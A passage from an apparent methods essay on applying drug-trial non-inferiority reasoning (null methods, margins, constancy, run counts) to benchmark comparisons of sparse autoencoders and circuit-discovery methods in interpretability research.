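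Explained variance had a similar weakness in a test on artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, where some features were far more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

### The three tests on real numbers

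The same paper has enough data for a three-arm comparison. Suppose BatchTopK is the reference, JumpReLU is the new method and BatchTopK with a frozen decoder is the null method. The table shows their causal editing scores on two layers of Gemma-2-2B, with 95% intervals calculated as before.

| | Layer 12 | Layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (C) | 0.720 | 0.512 |
| New (T) | 0.722 | 0.511 |
| Null (N) | 0.554 | 0.493 |
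| Interval for C − N | 0.065 to 0.267 | −0.007 to 0.045 |
| Interval for T − N | 0.074 to 0.262 | −0.011 to 0.047 |
| Interval for C − T | −0.110 to 0.106 | −0.025 to 0.027 |

The reference and the new method are almost exactly tied on both layers. Without the null method, layer 19 would look like the better evidence, because with a margin of 0.03 the new method would pass on layer 19 (the upper end for C − T is 0.027) and fail on layer 12 (0.106).

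The null method's result reverses this reading. On layer 19, it scored nearly as well as the two trained SAEs, and neither of them beat it convincingly. All three scores are close to 0.5. An edit that did nothing would score roughly the same, because it would preserve every other fact but never change the target, so this looks like the case in which neither drug works.

A failed training run in the Llama experiments supports this explanation. One JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and scored 0.500 on sparse probing, which is no better than guessing. Its causal editing score was still 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained SAE.

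On layer 12, the reference and the new method both beat the null method, so the benchmark can expose at least this kind of failure. But three seeds are too few to show that the new method is non-inferior on this layer. It could still be 0.106 worse than the reference, whose advantage over the null method may be as small as 0.065. The reference's standard deviation across seeds was also 0.049, far higher than for the SAEs that Vafaii and colleagues trained, where it was at most 0.009 on RAVEL.

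### Is a frozen SAE a real placebo?

The three frozen baselines are imperfect placebos because each still learns something. A defender of SAEs could say that the baselines score well because they are partly trained SAEs, and that their scores therefore don't count against the benchmarks.

This objection is strongest for the soft-frozen decoder, because its constraint still lets directions move substantially towards real features. In Gemma-2-2B's activations, which have 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a direction starts out nearly perpendicular to almost any target. It can therefore keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach about 0.6 with the target, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

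Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder could hardly find real features. They calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions is practically zero. This shows that the SAE can't align closely with most features, but its directions could still move partway toward them. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, causal editing fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and one-feature probing from 0.659 to 0.637, so most of the score doesn't depend on the looser limit. Even at 0.95, a direction can still reach a similarity of about 0.3 with a target.

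The researchers chose the soft-frozen SAE as a baseline because ordinary SAEs also seem to stay near their random starting directions early in training. In one JumpReLU run, most directions had moved little after 5% of the training, when the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. They take this as a sign that SAEs get good scores without discovering much. It could also mean that the soft-frozen SAE is close to an ordinary SAE, in which case it is more like a weaker version of the method than a useless one.

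Whether the fully frozen decoder is a null method depends on the test. Sparse probing and automated interpretation use only the encoder, which this baseline trains normally, so it is not a null method on those two tests. The frozen encoder is a better choice there, and it did worse, scoring 0.638 on one-feature probing. That is close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from a raw activation channel without an SAE.

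Drug trials have a similar complication. The FDA's 2001 guideline notes that some placebos are not fully inactive. A skin cream without the drug, for example, may still soothe the skin. Comparing against the plain cream measures what the drug adds, but measuring the combined effect of drug and cream requires a group that gets no treatment. Similarly, comparing against an SAE with a frozen decoder measures what learning the directions adds, and comparing against one with a frozen encoder measures what learning the encoder weights adds. To measure what all of the training adds, the researcher needs an SAE that is random throughout.

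Chanin tested one. It had random weights in both halves and a threshold set so that about as many features fired per token as in the public SAE. (The tests were partly smaller versions of the standard ones, so the scores differ from others in the paper.)

| Test | Intact SAE | Shuffled directions | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, five features, 113 datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
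| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The intact SAE beat the fully random one by a wide margin on all four tests, so these benchmarks can expose a completely useless SAE. The random SAE's scores are still surprisingly high. Guessing would give 0.5 on the probing tests, and someone who saw only the random SAE's 0.744 might think it came from a weak but meaningful SAE. The score is high because the language model's activations already contain the concepts, and the test searches thousands of random features for the five that happen to follow a concept best and trains a probe on them.

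The null method should be random in the part of the SAE that the claim is about. A benchmark that separates a trained SAE from a random one can support the claim that a new SAE does something. To support the claim that the new SAE's directions are as good as the reference's, the benchmark must also separate a trained SAE from one with random directions. For claims about SAEs in general, the safest choice is to include an SAE with a frozen encoder, one with a frozen decoder and one that is fully random.

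### Chanin's audit of SAEBench

A null method shows whether a benchmark can detect a total failure. Most "on par" claims compare two methods that both work to some degree, so the benchmark also has to detect smaller differences. Chanin examined six SAEBench tests for this, including the three from the opening table of this reference and the 113-dataset version of sparse probing. The other two need a short explanation:

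- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned a false shortcut, for example because all the doctors in its training data were men. The test deletes the features most closely linked to gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one probe for each of several classes, such as professions. It deletes the features that matter most to one probe and measures how much more that probe suffers than the others.

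Both tests have a setting for the number of features to delete, and the standard choice is 10.

The audit began with the noise measurements described earlier. The smallest reliable difference between two single runs is 3.93 times the standard deviation. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, explained below.

| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference | Variance due to SAE variant |
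|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 | 27% |
| Probing, 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 | 25% |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | 25% |
| Default probing, five features | 0.852 | 0.012 | 9% |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 | 16% |
| Default probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 | 5% |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 | 9% |
| SCR, 500 features deleted | 0.351 | 0.086 | 5% |
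| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 | 5% |
| TPP, 500 features deleted | 0.345 | 0.039 | 5% |

For TPP with 50 deletions, two SAEs would have to differ by almost the whole average score before a single run of each could separate them. RAVEL averages two scores. The one that measures whether the target fact changes had a standard deviation of 0.019, and the one that measures whether other facts survive had a standard deviation of 0.018. Their average had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so the two must have moved in opposite directions. A paper that reports only one of them needs a much larger difference to separate two SAEs.

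These thresholds cover only the noise from re-running a test. To include training noise, Chanin took the four close SAE variants mentioned earlier and scored them at several points in training. Each score could then vary with the variant, the training seed and the point in training. On default one-feature probing, where a different variant had won with each seed, the variant accounted for only 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%.

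Chanin calculated that pure noise would produce a share above 20% for the variant less than once in 1,000 tries. Only seven of 34 scores exceeded that level: four measures of reconstruction, RAVEL, and the 113-dataset probing test with one and with five features. A tie between similar SAEs on a test with a low share is weak evidence, because the results don't show that the test can rank them. The test may still be sensitive, since the four variants may really be almost equally good at what it measures.

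### Scores that fall when the SAE improves

More runs can reduce noise, but they can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. Chanin found two kinds of evidence that SCR and TPP have this problem.

The first comes from training. More training should produce a better SAE, much as drug researchers sometimes check that a higher dose has a larger effect. Chanin trained four quite different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, sparse probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL all improved, but SCR and TPP scores fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more deletions. At its standard setting of 10 deletions, SCR also fell for two of the four, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

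The experiment can't rule out that more training really makes an SAE worse at isolating a concept such as gender, because nobody knows the true features of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin therefore trained 35 SAEs of five designs on artificial data with 16,384 known features, and measured each SAE's true quality by how closely its directions matched those of the known features.

This set-up also let Chanin run a positive control, a perfect "oracle" SAE built from 4,096 of the true directions with exactly the right strengths. SCR at its standard setting ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 deletions, SCR had a rank correlation of −0.64 with the true ranking (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). At its standard setting, TPP had a correlation of almost exactly zero on the features that the SAEs were supposed to learn.

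Sparse probing did much better. On tasks built from the features that the SAEs should have learned, its correlation with true quality was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the task and the number of features. It still had trouble distinguishing between good SAEs. The near-perfect scores mentioned above, from single-feature tasks with 16-feature probes, came from SAEs whose true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

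Artificial data may not resemble a real language model, and the results depended partly on how the data was set up. When Chanin changed how often or how strongly the features fired, SCR's correlation with true quality at the standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Automated interpretation and RAVEL have not been tested this way, because they need real text and a real language model.

Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and considers the 113-dataset version of sparse probing the most reliable of the six tests. The evidence for that ranking is good, since this version has low noise, improves with training and separated the four large SAEs best. But it only just separated the close variants. The shuffled SAE also gets full marks on it, so it can't support any claim about directions.

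### When a benchmark fails

If the reference method does not beat a suitable null method, or if a positive control scores poorly, the benchmark cannot support a claim that the new method is "on par" with the reference, however close their scores are. The researcher may still be able to support the claim in another way.

A failure does not mean that the reference is useless. The FDA's example is aspirin after a heart attack. The largest placebo-controlled trial found no effect, although the other trials all favoured the drug. If the interval for C − N is wide, running more seeds may narrow it enough to give a clear answer.

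If the interval is narrow and close to zero, the benchmark needs to change. More varied data and more careful tuning of the probes can help, as the 113-dataset version of sparse probing suggests. A different layer or model can also help, given RAVEL's results on layers 12 and 19. The researcher should choose the new setting using only the scores of the reference and the null method, because someone who has seen the new method's scores could pick a layer where it does well.

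The researcher can also try to show that the new method is superior. The FDA's 2001 guideline says that if a standard drug's failures to beat a placebo are more than occasional and nobody can explain them, only a result showing that the new drug is superior can be interpreted. A new SAE that clearly beat both the reference and the null method on layer 19 would be an interesting result, because the benchmark would have detected a difference. This approach does not work for SCR, because if a perfect SAE can lose to an imperfect one, the worse method may score higher.

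When none of this is possible, the researcher should leave the benchmark out of the claim but still publish the scores of all three arms, so that the next group doesn't mistake a tie on that benchmark for evidence.

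## Setting the margin

No margin may exceed M1, the reference method's advantage over a null method. Drug regulators therefore estimate M1 first and then judge how much of that advantage a new treatment may lose, an amount called M2.

### The regulator's method

The FDA's standard procedure has three steps:

1. Pool the past trials that compared the standard drug with a placebo, and compute a 95% confidence interval for the drug's advantage.
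2. Take the cautious end of that interval, the one nearest zero, as M1.
3. Decide how much of M1 the new drug may lose. This amount is M2, the margin for the new trial.

The second step is cautious because an M1 that is too large could let a drug with no effect pass.

The FDA's evaluation of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, shows the arithmetic. In past trials, the standard drug, streptokinase, had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo. The lower bound of that estimate, 2.1 points, became M1. A new drug had to keep at least half of M1, so M2 was 1.05 points.

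In the new trial, INJECT, the death rate after 35 days was 0.51 percentage points lower on reteplase than on streptokinase. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in the death rate from switching to reteplase ran from −1.98 to 0.96 points. Its upper end was below the margin of 1.05, so reteplase passed, and it later went on sale.

A margin of 1.05 percentage points still allows about ten extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The investigators had planned a similar margin of 1 point. BestBETs' short evidence review, *Reteplase versus streptokinase for thrombolysis of acute ST elevation myocardial infarction*, objects that a loss of that size could cancel half of the proven benefit. More data can't settle this objection, because it is about how many extra deaths are acceptable.

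According to the FDA, large heart disease trials usually set M2 at half of M1, and antibiotic trials, where the drugs have large effects, usually use a margin of 10 to 15 percentage points. A wider margin can be reasonable if the outcome is reversible or the new drug has another advantage, such as fewer side effects.

The FDA is stricter about M1 than about M2. It may accept a drug that narrowly misses M2, for example by ruling out a loss of 52% of M1 instead of 50%. It would rarely accept a drug that fails to rule out a loss of all of M1.

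### Fixed margins and the synthesis method

The procedure above is the fixed-margin method. The main alternative, the synthesis method, combines the old and new trials in one calculation. The two methods differ in how they add up random error.

Let P be the true result on placebo. Let SE_H be the standard error of the historical estimate of C − P, and SE_N the standard error of the new trial's estimate of C − T. (A standard error is the typical size of an estimate's random error.) With M1 as the margin, the fixed-margin method requires the largest plausible loss to be smaller than the smallest plausible advantage:

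(C − T) + 1.96 × SE_N < (C − P) − 1.96 × SE_H

Moving the terms around gives a condition on the new drug's estimated advantage over a placebo:

(C − P) − (C − T) > 1.96 × (SE_H + SE_N)

The synthesis method starts from the same estimated advantage but uses the ordinary rule for combining independent errors:

(C − P) − (C − T) > 1.96 × √(SE_H² + SE_N²)

The fixed-margin method is harder to pass because it adds the two standard errors, and their sum is always larger than the square root of their summed squares. In effect, it allows for both estimates being wrong in the unfavourable direction at once, by 1.96 standard errors each, which rarely happens when the errors are independent. The difference is greatest when the two standard errors are equal, in which case the fixed-margin allowance is 41% larger.

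For reteplase, SE_H was about 0.26 and SE_N about 0.75. The estimated advantage over a placebo is 2.6 + 0.51 = 3.11 points. The lower end of the interval is 1.14 by the fixed-margin method (the 2.1 from the old trials minus the 0.96 from the new one) and about 1.56 by the synthesis method. Reteplase is better than a placebo by both methods, but a weaker drug could pass one test and fail the other.

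The FDA recommends the fixed-margin method for ruling out a loss of M1, and regards the method's larger standard error as some protection if the standard drug now works slightly less well than it used to. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, is less reassured because the size of this protection depends on the noise in the new trial, so nobody knows it in advance and it may be too small. According to its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the EMA therefore usually expects companies to show that the new drug also keeps part of the old one's effect. The FDA accepts the synthesis method for M2. Another drawback of this method is that it gives no margin in units of the outcome, so doctors can't judge beforehand whether the permitted loss is acceptable.

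A benchmark comparison that includes a null method doesn't need historical trials, but neither formula applies directly, because the reference's score appears in both differences and their errors are no longer independent. There is a simpler test for keeping half of the advantage. With N as the null method's score, the new method has to score above the midpoint between the reference and the null method:

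T − (C + N)/2 > 0

If s_T, s_C and s_N are the standard errors of the three average scores, and the runs are independent, the standard error of this quantity is √(s_T² + s_C²/4 + s_N²/4). The lower end of its 95% interval has to be above zero. The test makes sense only if the reference has first beaten the null method.

### The European draft

In its 2005 guideline on margins, the EMA requires both clinical and statistical reasons for a margin and says that no single rule can cover every situation. A draft replacement was open for public consultation from November 2025 to 31 May 2026. In August 2026 the EMA still listed it as a draft, so it had not replaced the 2005 guideline.

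The draft differs from the American guidance on two points that matter for benchmarks. The first is the practice of requiring a new treatment to keep half of the established treatment's effect. The EMA accepts a retained fraction as a statistical safeguard but not as a clinical reason for a margin, because losing half of a very large effect could be disastrous for patients.

The second is whether a drug's other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows this, but the EMA does not let a company planning a trial widen the margin for advantages the drug is only assumed to have. It prefers the company to show that the drug works and then demonstrate the other advantage as a separate result.

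The European rule suits interpretability better. Without it, a researcher whose SAE takes a tenth as much compute to train could use the saving to excuse almost any loss in performance. It's clearer to set the margin by what users need, demonstrate the saving separately, and let readers decide whether the saving makes up for missing the margin.

### A margin for sparse probing

On one-feature sparse probing, Korznikov and colleagues report 0.72 for a fully trained SAE and 0.69 for the best frozen SAE from the previous section, whose directions stayed random. On these figures, M1 is at most 0.03, and a margin that keeps half of the trained SAE's advantage is 0.015.

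Measuring the advantage from random guessing, which scores 0.50, would instead give an M1 of 0.22 and a half-retention margin of 0.11. The frozen SAE scores only 0.03 below the trained one, so it would easily pass as "no worse". The table adds two null methods that lie in between.

| Null method | Score | M1 | Half-retention margin | Would a loss of 0.03 fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.11 | Yes |
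| SAE with frozen encoder | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.04 | Yes |
| One raw activation channel | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.035 | Yes |
| SAE with frozen decoder | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.015 | No |

(The score for the raw channel comes from Karvonen and colleagues' separate experiments, so that row is only a rough guide.)

The right row depends on which part of the SAE the claim is about. The margin can be at most 0.015 for a claim about directions and 0.04 for a claim about when features fire. Random guessing is the wrong baseline for either claim, because most of the 0.22 comes from the language model's activations, not the SAE.

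These are all point estimates, but the regulator's method uses the lower, more cautious end of the interval. For the trained SAE minus the best frozen one, the 95% interval calculated earlier runs from −0.025 to 0.083. The cautious value of M1 is therefore below zero, so these three training seeds don't support any margin for a claim about directions. More seeds might give a positive lower bound, but it would still be smaller than the average advantage across those seeds.

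For causal editing, the trained SAE scored 0.72 and the soft-frozen one 0.73, so M1 is −0.01 even at the point estimate and no margin exists.

If the null method is instead the fully frozen decoder, M1 on the same layer is 0.065, the cautious end of the interval, and the half-retention margin is about 0.03. The choice of null method determines whether a margin exists, so the researcher should explain that choice as carefully as the margin itself.

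### Tying M2 to use

Keeping half of the advantage is only a convention. A better M2 would be based on how people use the method. The EMA suggests relating a margin to outcomes that matter to patients. For interpretability, a comparable outcome is the number of hidden faults an auditor would miss when inspecting a model.

If the task is to classify texts, a loss of 0.015 in probing accuracy means 15 more errors per 1,000 texts, and a loss of 0.11 means 110 more. In an audit, the effect depends on how many traces each fault leaves. The table shows how many of 1,000 faults the auditor would miss, assuming for simplicity that probing accuracy is also the chance of noticing one trace of a fault and that the auditor notices each trace independently.

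| Accuracy | Each fault leaves one trace | Each fault leaves three traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 (reference) | 280 | 22 |
| 0.705 (loss of 0.015) | 295 | 26 |
| 0.61 (loss of 0.11) | 390 | 59 |

An auditor who could tolerate 20 more missed faults per 1,000 would accept the smaller loss whether faults have one trace or three, but would reject the larger loss in both cases. An auditor who could tolerate 40 more would also accept the larger loss for faults with three traces, but not for faults with one. The right benchmark margin therefore depends on how many traces the faults have and how many more misses the auditor can tolerate.

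Real audits are more complicated, and SAEBench provides no way to convert its scores into missed faults. There is reason to doubt that a simple conversion exists, because Chanin's shuffled SAE shows no loss in its probing score even though it would not work for an auditor who edits features to test a suspicion.

The EMA has the same concern about medical outcomes that are only weakly related, or related to an unknown degree. The most direct solution is to measure the outcome itself. Researchers could plant known faults in a set of models, give auditors either the reference or the new method, and set the margin in faults found. This would take far more work than running a benchmark. It would take less work to run the experiment once, with several methods of different quality, and check whether benchmark scores predict the number of faults found. Until someone has done this for a benchmark,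 an M2 stated in that benchmark's points is a guess about usefulness, and the paper should present it as one.

### The constancy assumption

A drug company that sets M1 from old trials assumes that the standard drug's advantage over a placebo has not changed since then, which is called the constancy assumption. If that advantage has shrunk, the margin may be larger than the standard drug's whole remaining effect, and a new drug that works no better than a placebo could pass.

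After the streptokinase trials, heart attack patients became less likely to die even without the drug, so the same proportional benefit saved fewer lives and a margin of 1.05 percentage points became too wide. The FDA therefore set margins for later clot-dissolving drugs as ratios of death rates. One of these drugs, tenecteplase, was compared with a standard drug that reduced the risk of death to at most 0.78 of the placebo risk. Keeping half of that reduction meant a risk of at most 0.89 of the placebo risk, so the margin was 0.89/0.78, or 1.14 times the risk on the standard drug. Tenecteplase passed because the upper confidence limit in its trial was 1.104.

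Duro, Julious and Ren (2022), in *An investigation of the constancy of effect in Cochrane systematic reviews*, tested the constancy assumption across medicine. They took 236 meta-analyses, covering 2,489 placebo-controlled trials, from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. For each meta-analysis, they used the pooled result of the earlier trials to predict the result of the latest one. They conclude that the latest trial's effect was about 12% smaller than predicted.

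The 12% comes from a regression slope of 0.88, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.01, so the slope alone is compatible with no shrinkage. But the model also predicted smaller effects for more recent trials, and effects declined over time in 58.5% of the meta-analyses. Selection may explain some of the decline. If researchers run a second trial only when the first is significant, the first will tend to overstate the effect. Duro and colleagues cite a calculated overstatement of 11% for a first trial with an 80% chance of success. New interpretability methods probably have a similar problem, since a method that does badly in its first test is less likely to become a reference.

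A margin that keeps half of the effect can absorb a 12% decline, but the effect can change much more between interpretability settings. In the causal editing results of Korznikov and colleagues, the trained SAE's advantage over the frozen decoder fell from 0.166 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to 0.019 at layer 19, a decline of 89%.

Reusing the layer 12 margin of about 0.03 on layer 19 would have let the new SAE pass, even though that margin allowed a loss larger than the reference's entire observed advantage on layer 19.

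Other evidence is mixed on whether a difference between methods carries over from one setting to another. In Chanin's tests of five-feature probing, an intact SAE beat a fully random one by 0.114 on the default datasets and by 0.136 on the set of 113, so this advantage carried over fairly well. But in *AxBench*, the loss from replacing prompting with ReFT-r1 varied about tenfold between settings. The ratio of the two methods' scores was no more stable, with ReFT-r1 reaching 91% of prompting's score in one setting and 37% in another.

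Matching layers by number doesn't guarantee similar conditions either, since the attention heads that Trott studied varied in position from model to model.

These results cover few methods and models, but they are enough to rule out assuming constancy by default. Researchers can easily avoid the assumption by measuring the null method again in every setting that the claim covers. They still need it if they take M1 from an older paper or extend the claim to an untested model. A narrow confidence interval from many seeds on one layer doesn't remove that need, because it describes the advantage on that layer only.

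When researchers pool several settings, they should include the unfavourable ones. The FDA warns that leaving out a trial in which the standard drug failed makes M1 too large, and leaving out layer 19 would have the same effect. If the advantage varies a lot, a separate margin for each setting is safer than one based on the average.

### Is every margin arbitrary?

Critics can object that the whole test depends on an arbitrary margin. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, drug companies similarly complained that M2 was "vaguely" and "subjectively" defined in the FDA's 2010 draft, and the final version gave no new definition.

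The objection is partly right. The FDA admits that one reason for keeping half of the effect, rather than 60% or more, is that stricter margins would make trials impractically large, which has nothing to do with what patients need. In its draft, the EMA rejects margins chosen because a trial can achieve them, and says a company in this position should acknowledge that it can't meet the usual standard. Researchers who run benchmarks have a weaker excuse, since extra seeds cost much less than extra patients.

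Margins in practice have also been wide. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected the margins of 174 trials. In the 38 trials that measured a continuous outcome, the median margin was 0.42 standard deviations. They then simulated each trial 10,000 times, assuming in their main scenario that 69% of new treatments were truly worse than the standard. In the median trial, 56% of the treatments that passed were worse. The typical margin filtered out few of the worse treatments, though some that passed would be only slightly worse, which a non-inferiority test permits by design.

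The choice of margin is still constrained, because M1 is measured and the margin cannot exceed it. In the sparse probing example, this rules out a margin of 0.11 for a claim about directions. Within that limit, M2 is a judgement that readers can dispute. Gladstone and Vach could criticise the margins in those trials only because the investigators had stated them.

Someone who calls two methods "on par" without stating a margin has still judged the observed difference to be small enough, but hasn't told the reader what difference would have been too large.

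A researcher can also report the result for several margins to show how much the choice matters. In the earlier example with 113 datasets, a new SAE that averaged 0.806 had a loss of at most 0.007. It would pass with a margin of either 0.01 or 0.02, so readers who disagree about which of the two to use would still reach the same conclusion. If the conclusion changes within the range of reasonable margins, the researcher should report that and leave the question open.

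### Margins chosen after the results

A researcher who sets the margin after seeing the results can always choose one that the new method will meet. If the loss is at most 0.043, for example, they can set the margin at 0.05 and report that the new method is no worse. The EMA strongly discourages setting or changing margins afterwards, since it's hard to convince anyone that the data didn't influence the choice. After a trial fails to show superiority, the FDA doesn't accept an unplanned finding of non-inferiority if the company set the margin once it knew the results.

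Benchmark researchers can avoid this problem by setting the margin before they score the new method. They first run the reference and the null method, compute M1, choose M2 and record it with a date. They then score all three methods with fresh seeds. If a published paper has no margin, a reader can work out M1 from the scores of the reference and a null method before looking at the new method's score.

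Choosing the margin after seeing the results makes the verdict unreliable, but the upper end of the confidence interval for C − T is still a valid limit on the loss. If a study had no margin, the researcher can therefore report that upper end as the smallest margin the data support.

With the same borrowed noise figures, the tightest margins for the cheaper SAE in the opening table are 0.013 for automated interpretation, 0.043 for sparse probing and −0.011 for RAVEL, where it scored higher.

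*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) reports a limit of this kind in a test of whether language models can tell when someone has altered their internal computation. Ferrara altered activations in some runs but not in matching sham runs, and asked eight open models whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of runs in the main experiment, the models' answers separated the two cases with an AUROC of about 0.5007, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Ferrara then used an equivalence test to show that any advantage over guessing was below 0.0015, rather than reporting only that the result was not significant.

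That limit is informative because the experiment could have detected a real ability. Ferrara had trained a model to report such changes, and it correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. The limit applies only to the models' yes-or-no answers taken together. One model always gave the same answer, but its stated confidence distinguished altered runs from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

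Ferrara compared models with guessing, not a new method with a reference, but the same kind of report would improve many "on par" claims. Readers learn more from "the loss is at most 0.043" than from "no significant difference", and they can compare the figure with their own margin. To call 0.043 small, the researcher also needs to report M1 and give a reason why users could accept the loss.

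## Sizing and analysing the comparison

After fixing the margin, the researcher has to decide how many runs to make and how to calculate the interval for C − T. Both decisions depend on which parts of the comparison could have come out differently by chance, which in turn depends on what the researcher is claiming.

### Sources of noise

| Source | What varies | Resample it for a claim about |
|---|---|---|
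| Test items | The texts, prompts or interventions in the benchmark | Inputs beyond this exact list |
| Evaluation seed | Random choices within a benchmark run, such as which features it samples | Anything, even two fixed SAEs |
| Training seed | Starting values and data order when the method is trained | A training method, as opposed to one trained SAE |
| Language model | The model under study | Models outside the test |
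| Automated judge | Descriptions and verdicts from the models that grade features | Any score that relies on a judge |

The earlier example claim was about average accuracy on 113 probing datasets, so the researcher can treat those datasets as fixed. For a claim about text classification in general, the 113 datasets are only a sample of possible tasks, and the interval has to account for how much the result could vary with a different sample.

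Language models are the hardest source of variation to resample. A paper that tests two models has only two observations at this level, so its 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the average, compared with 1.96 for a large sample. An interval that wide is useless in practice, which is another reason to limit the claim to the models tested.

Chanin tried to isolate the noise caused by automated judges by scoring the same 1,000 features in every run of automated interpretation. The standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002 on one SAE but stayed at 0.003 on another. With five runs each, these figures are too rough to show how much of the noise comes from the judge. Repeated runs with the same judge also can't show whether a different judge would have favoured the other method, so testing that requires a second judge model.

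### Thousands of prompts, one trained method

A common mistake is to treat thousands of prompts as thousands of independent tests of a method that the researcher trained only once. Krishnamachari calls this pseudoreplication, giving the example of a simulated network that handles a million data packets in one run. The packets share the same random set-up, so they amount to one experiment, and a standard error based on a million observations is far too small.

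Suppose two SAEs, one from each method, are scored on so many prompts that each score has a standard error of 0.002. The interval for the difference between these two SAEs extends about 0.006 on either side of the estimate. If retraining either SAE with a new seed would also shift its score by a standard deviation of 0.009, the largest that Vafaii and colleagues found on RAVEL, the interval for the difference between the two methods extends about 0.026 on either side. Doubling the number of prompts would reduce this only to 0.025.

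The reason is that the two kinds of noise shrink at different rates. If a researcher trains a method K times and evaluates each result R times, the variance of the average score is

σ²_train/K + σ²_eval/(K × R)

Extra evaluations reduce only the second term. With a single training run, the researcher can't even estimate the first.

Krishnamachari recommends reducing each independent run to one number, such as its average score, and doing the statistics on those numbers. Prompts are the right unit of analysis only when the claim is about one particular SAE, such as a public one that other people will use unchanged.

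### Circuits that change with the data

Circuit discovery usually has no training seed, but the circuit it finds depends on the prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much. They studied three small language models on three standard tasks:

- **Indirect object identification (IOI):** complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
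- **Greater-Than:** complete a span of years with a year later than the first.
- **Subject-verb agreement:** choose the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun.

For each task, they made 100 new datasets by bootstrap resampling (drawing prompts from the original dataset at random with replacement) and searched for the circuit again on each one. Their main search method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate how much each connection in the model matters, which is much faster than patching every connection.

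The comparison between circuits uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Identical circuits score 1. The table shows the average over pairs of circuits.

| Model | IOI | Greater-Than | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | not listed | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

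Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.34 share only about half their connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index averages at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Only one of the eight combinations meets that threshold.

Some of this instability comes from the language model itself. In GPT-2 Small, the exactly measured effect of a connection often had a standard deviation across prompts close to half its average. The gradient-based estimates were noisier, with standard deviations that often exceeded the average.

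The bootstrap figures may exaggerate the problem. Across the five combinations that the researchers tested with all three kinds of data, the average index was 0.43 with bootstrap datasets, 0.75 with newly generated ones and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. On IOI, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts with bootstrap datasets and only 15% with newly generated ones, so the set-ups probably differed in more than the sampling.

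In a non-inferiority comparison, a tie in performance doesn't mean that two methods found the same circuit. Méloux and colleagues tried seven settings of the circuit search on the Greater-Than task with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Six of them produced circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, yet their overlap with a typical circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1.00. If the claim is that a new method finds the same circuit as the reference, the fair standard is how well the reference agrees with itself on new data.

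Second, the 100 resamples are drawn from the same dataset, so they shouldn't be counted as 100 independent datasets. For GPT-2 Small on IOI, the rate of disagreement with the full model averaged 0.11 across resamples, and the standard deviation of 0.027 estimates the standard error of a result from one dataset. Reducing that standard error requires more prompts, because adding resamples only makes the estimate of it more precise. If two discovery methods both had this standard error and used separate prompts, the 95% interval for their difference would extend about 0.075 on either side of the estimate.

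### How many runs

The simplest case is a comparison of two fixed SAEs in which only the evaluation seed varies. Let s be the standard deviation between runs and n the number of runs per method. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n).

The new method passes if the observed loss plus 1.96 standard errors is below M. If the two methods are truly equal, the observed loss will be less than 1.28 standard errors nine times out of ten. The researcher therefore has a 90% chance of passing when M equals 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors, which gives

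n = 2s²(1.96 + 1.28)²/M²

For one-feature sparse probing, Chanin's s was 0.009. A margin of 0.015, the half-retention margin from the previous section, needs 8 runs per method. A margin of 0.005 needs 69, because dividing the margin by three multiplies the number of runs by nine.

With three runs per method and a margin of 0.015, a new SAE that was exactly as good as the reference would have at best an even chance of passing. If the new SAE is actually worse by 0.005, the researcher has to replace M in the formula with M − 0.005, which raises the required number of runs from 8 to 18.

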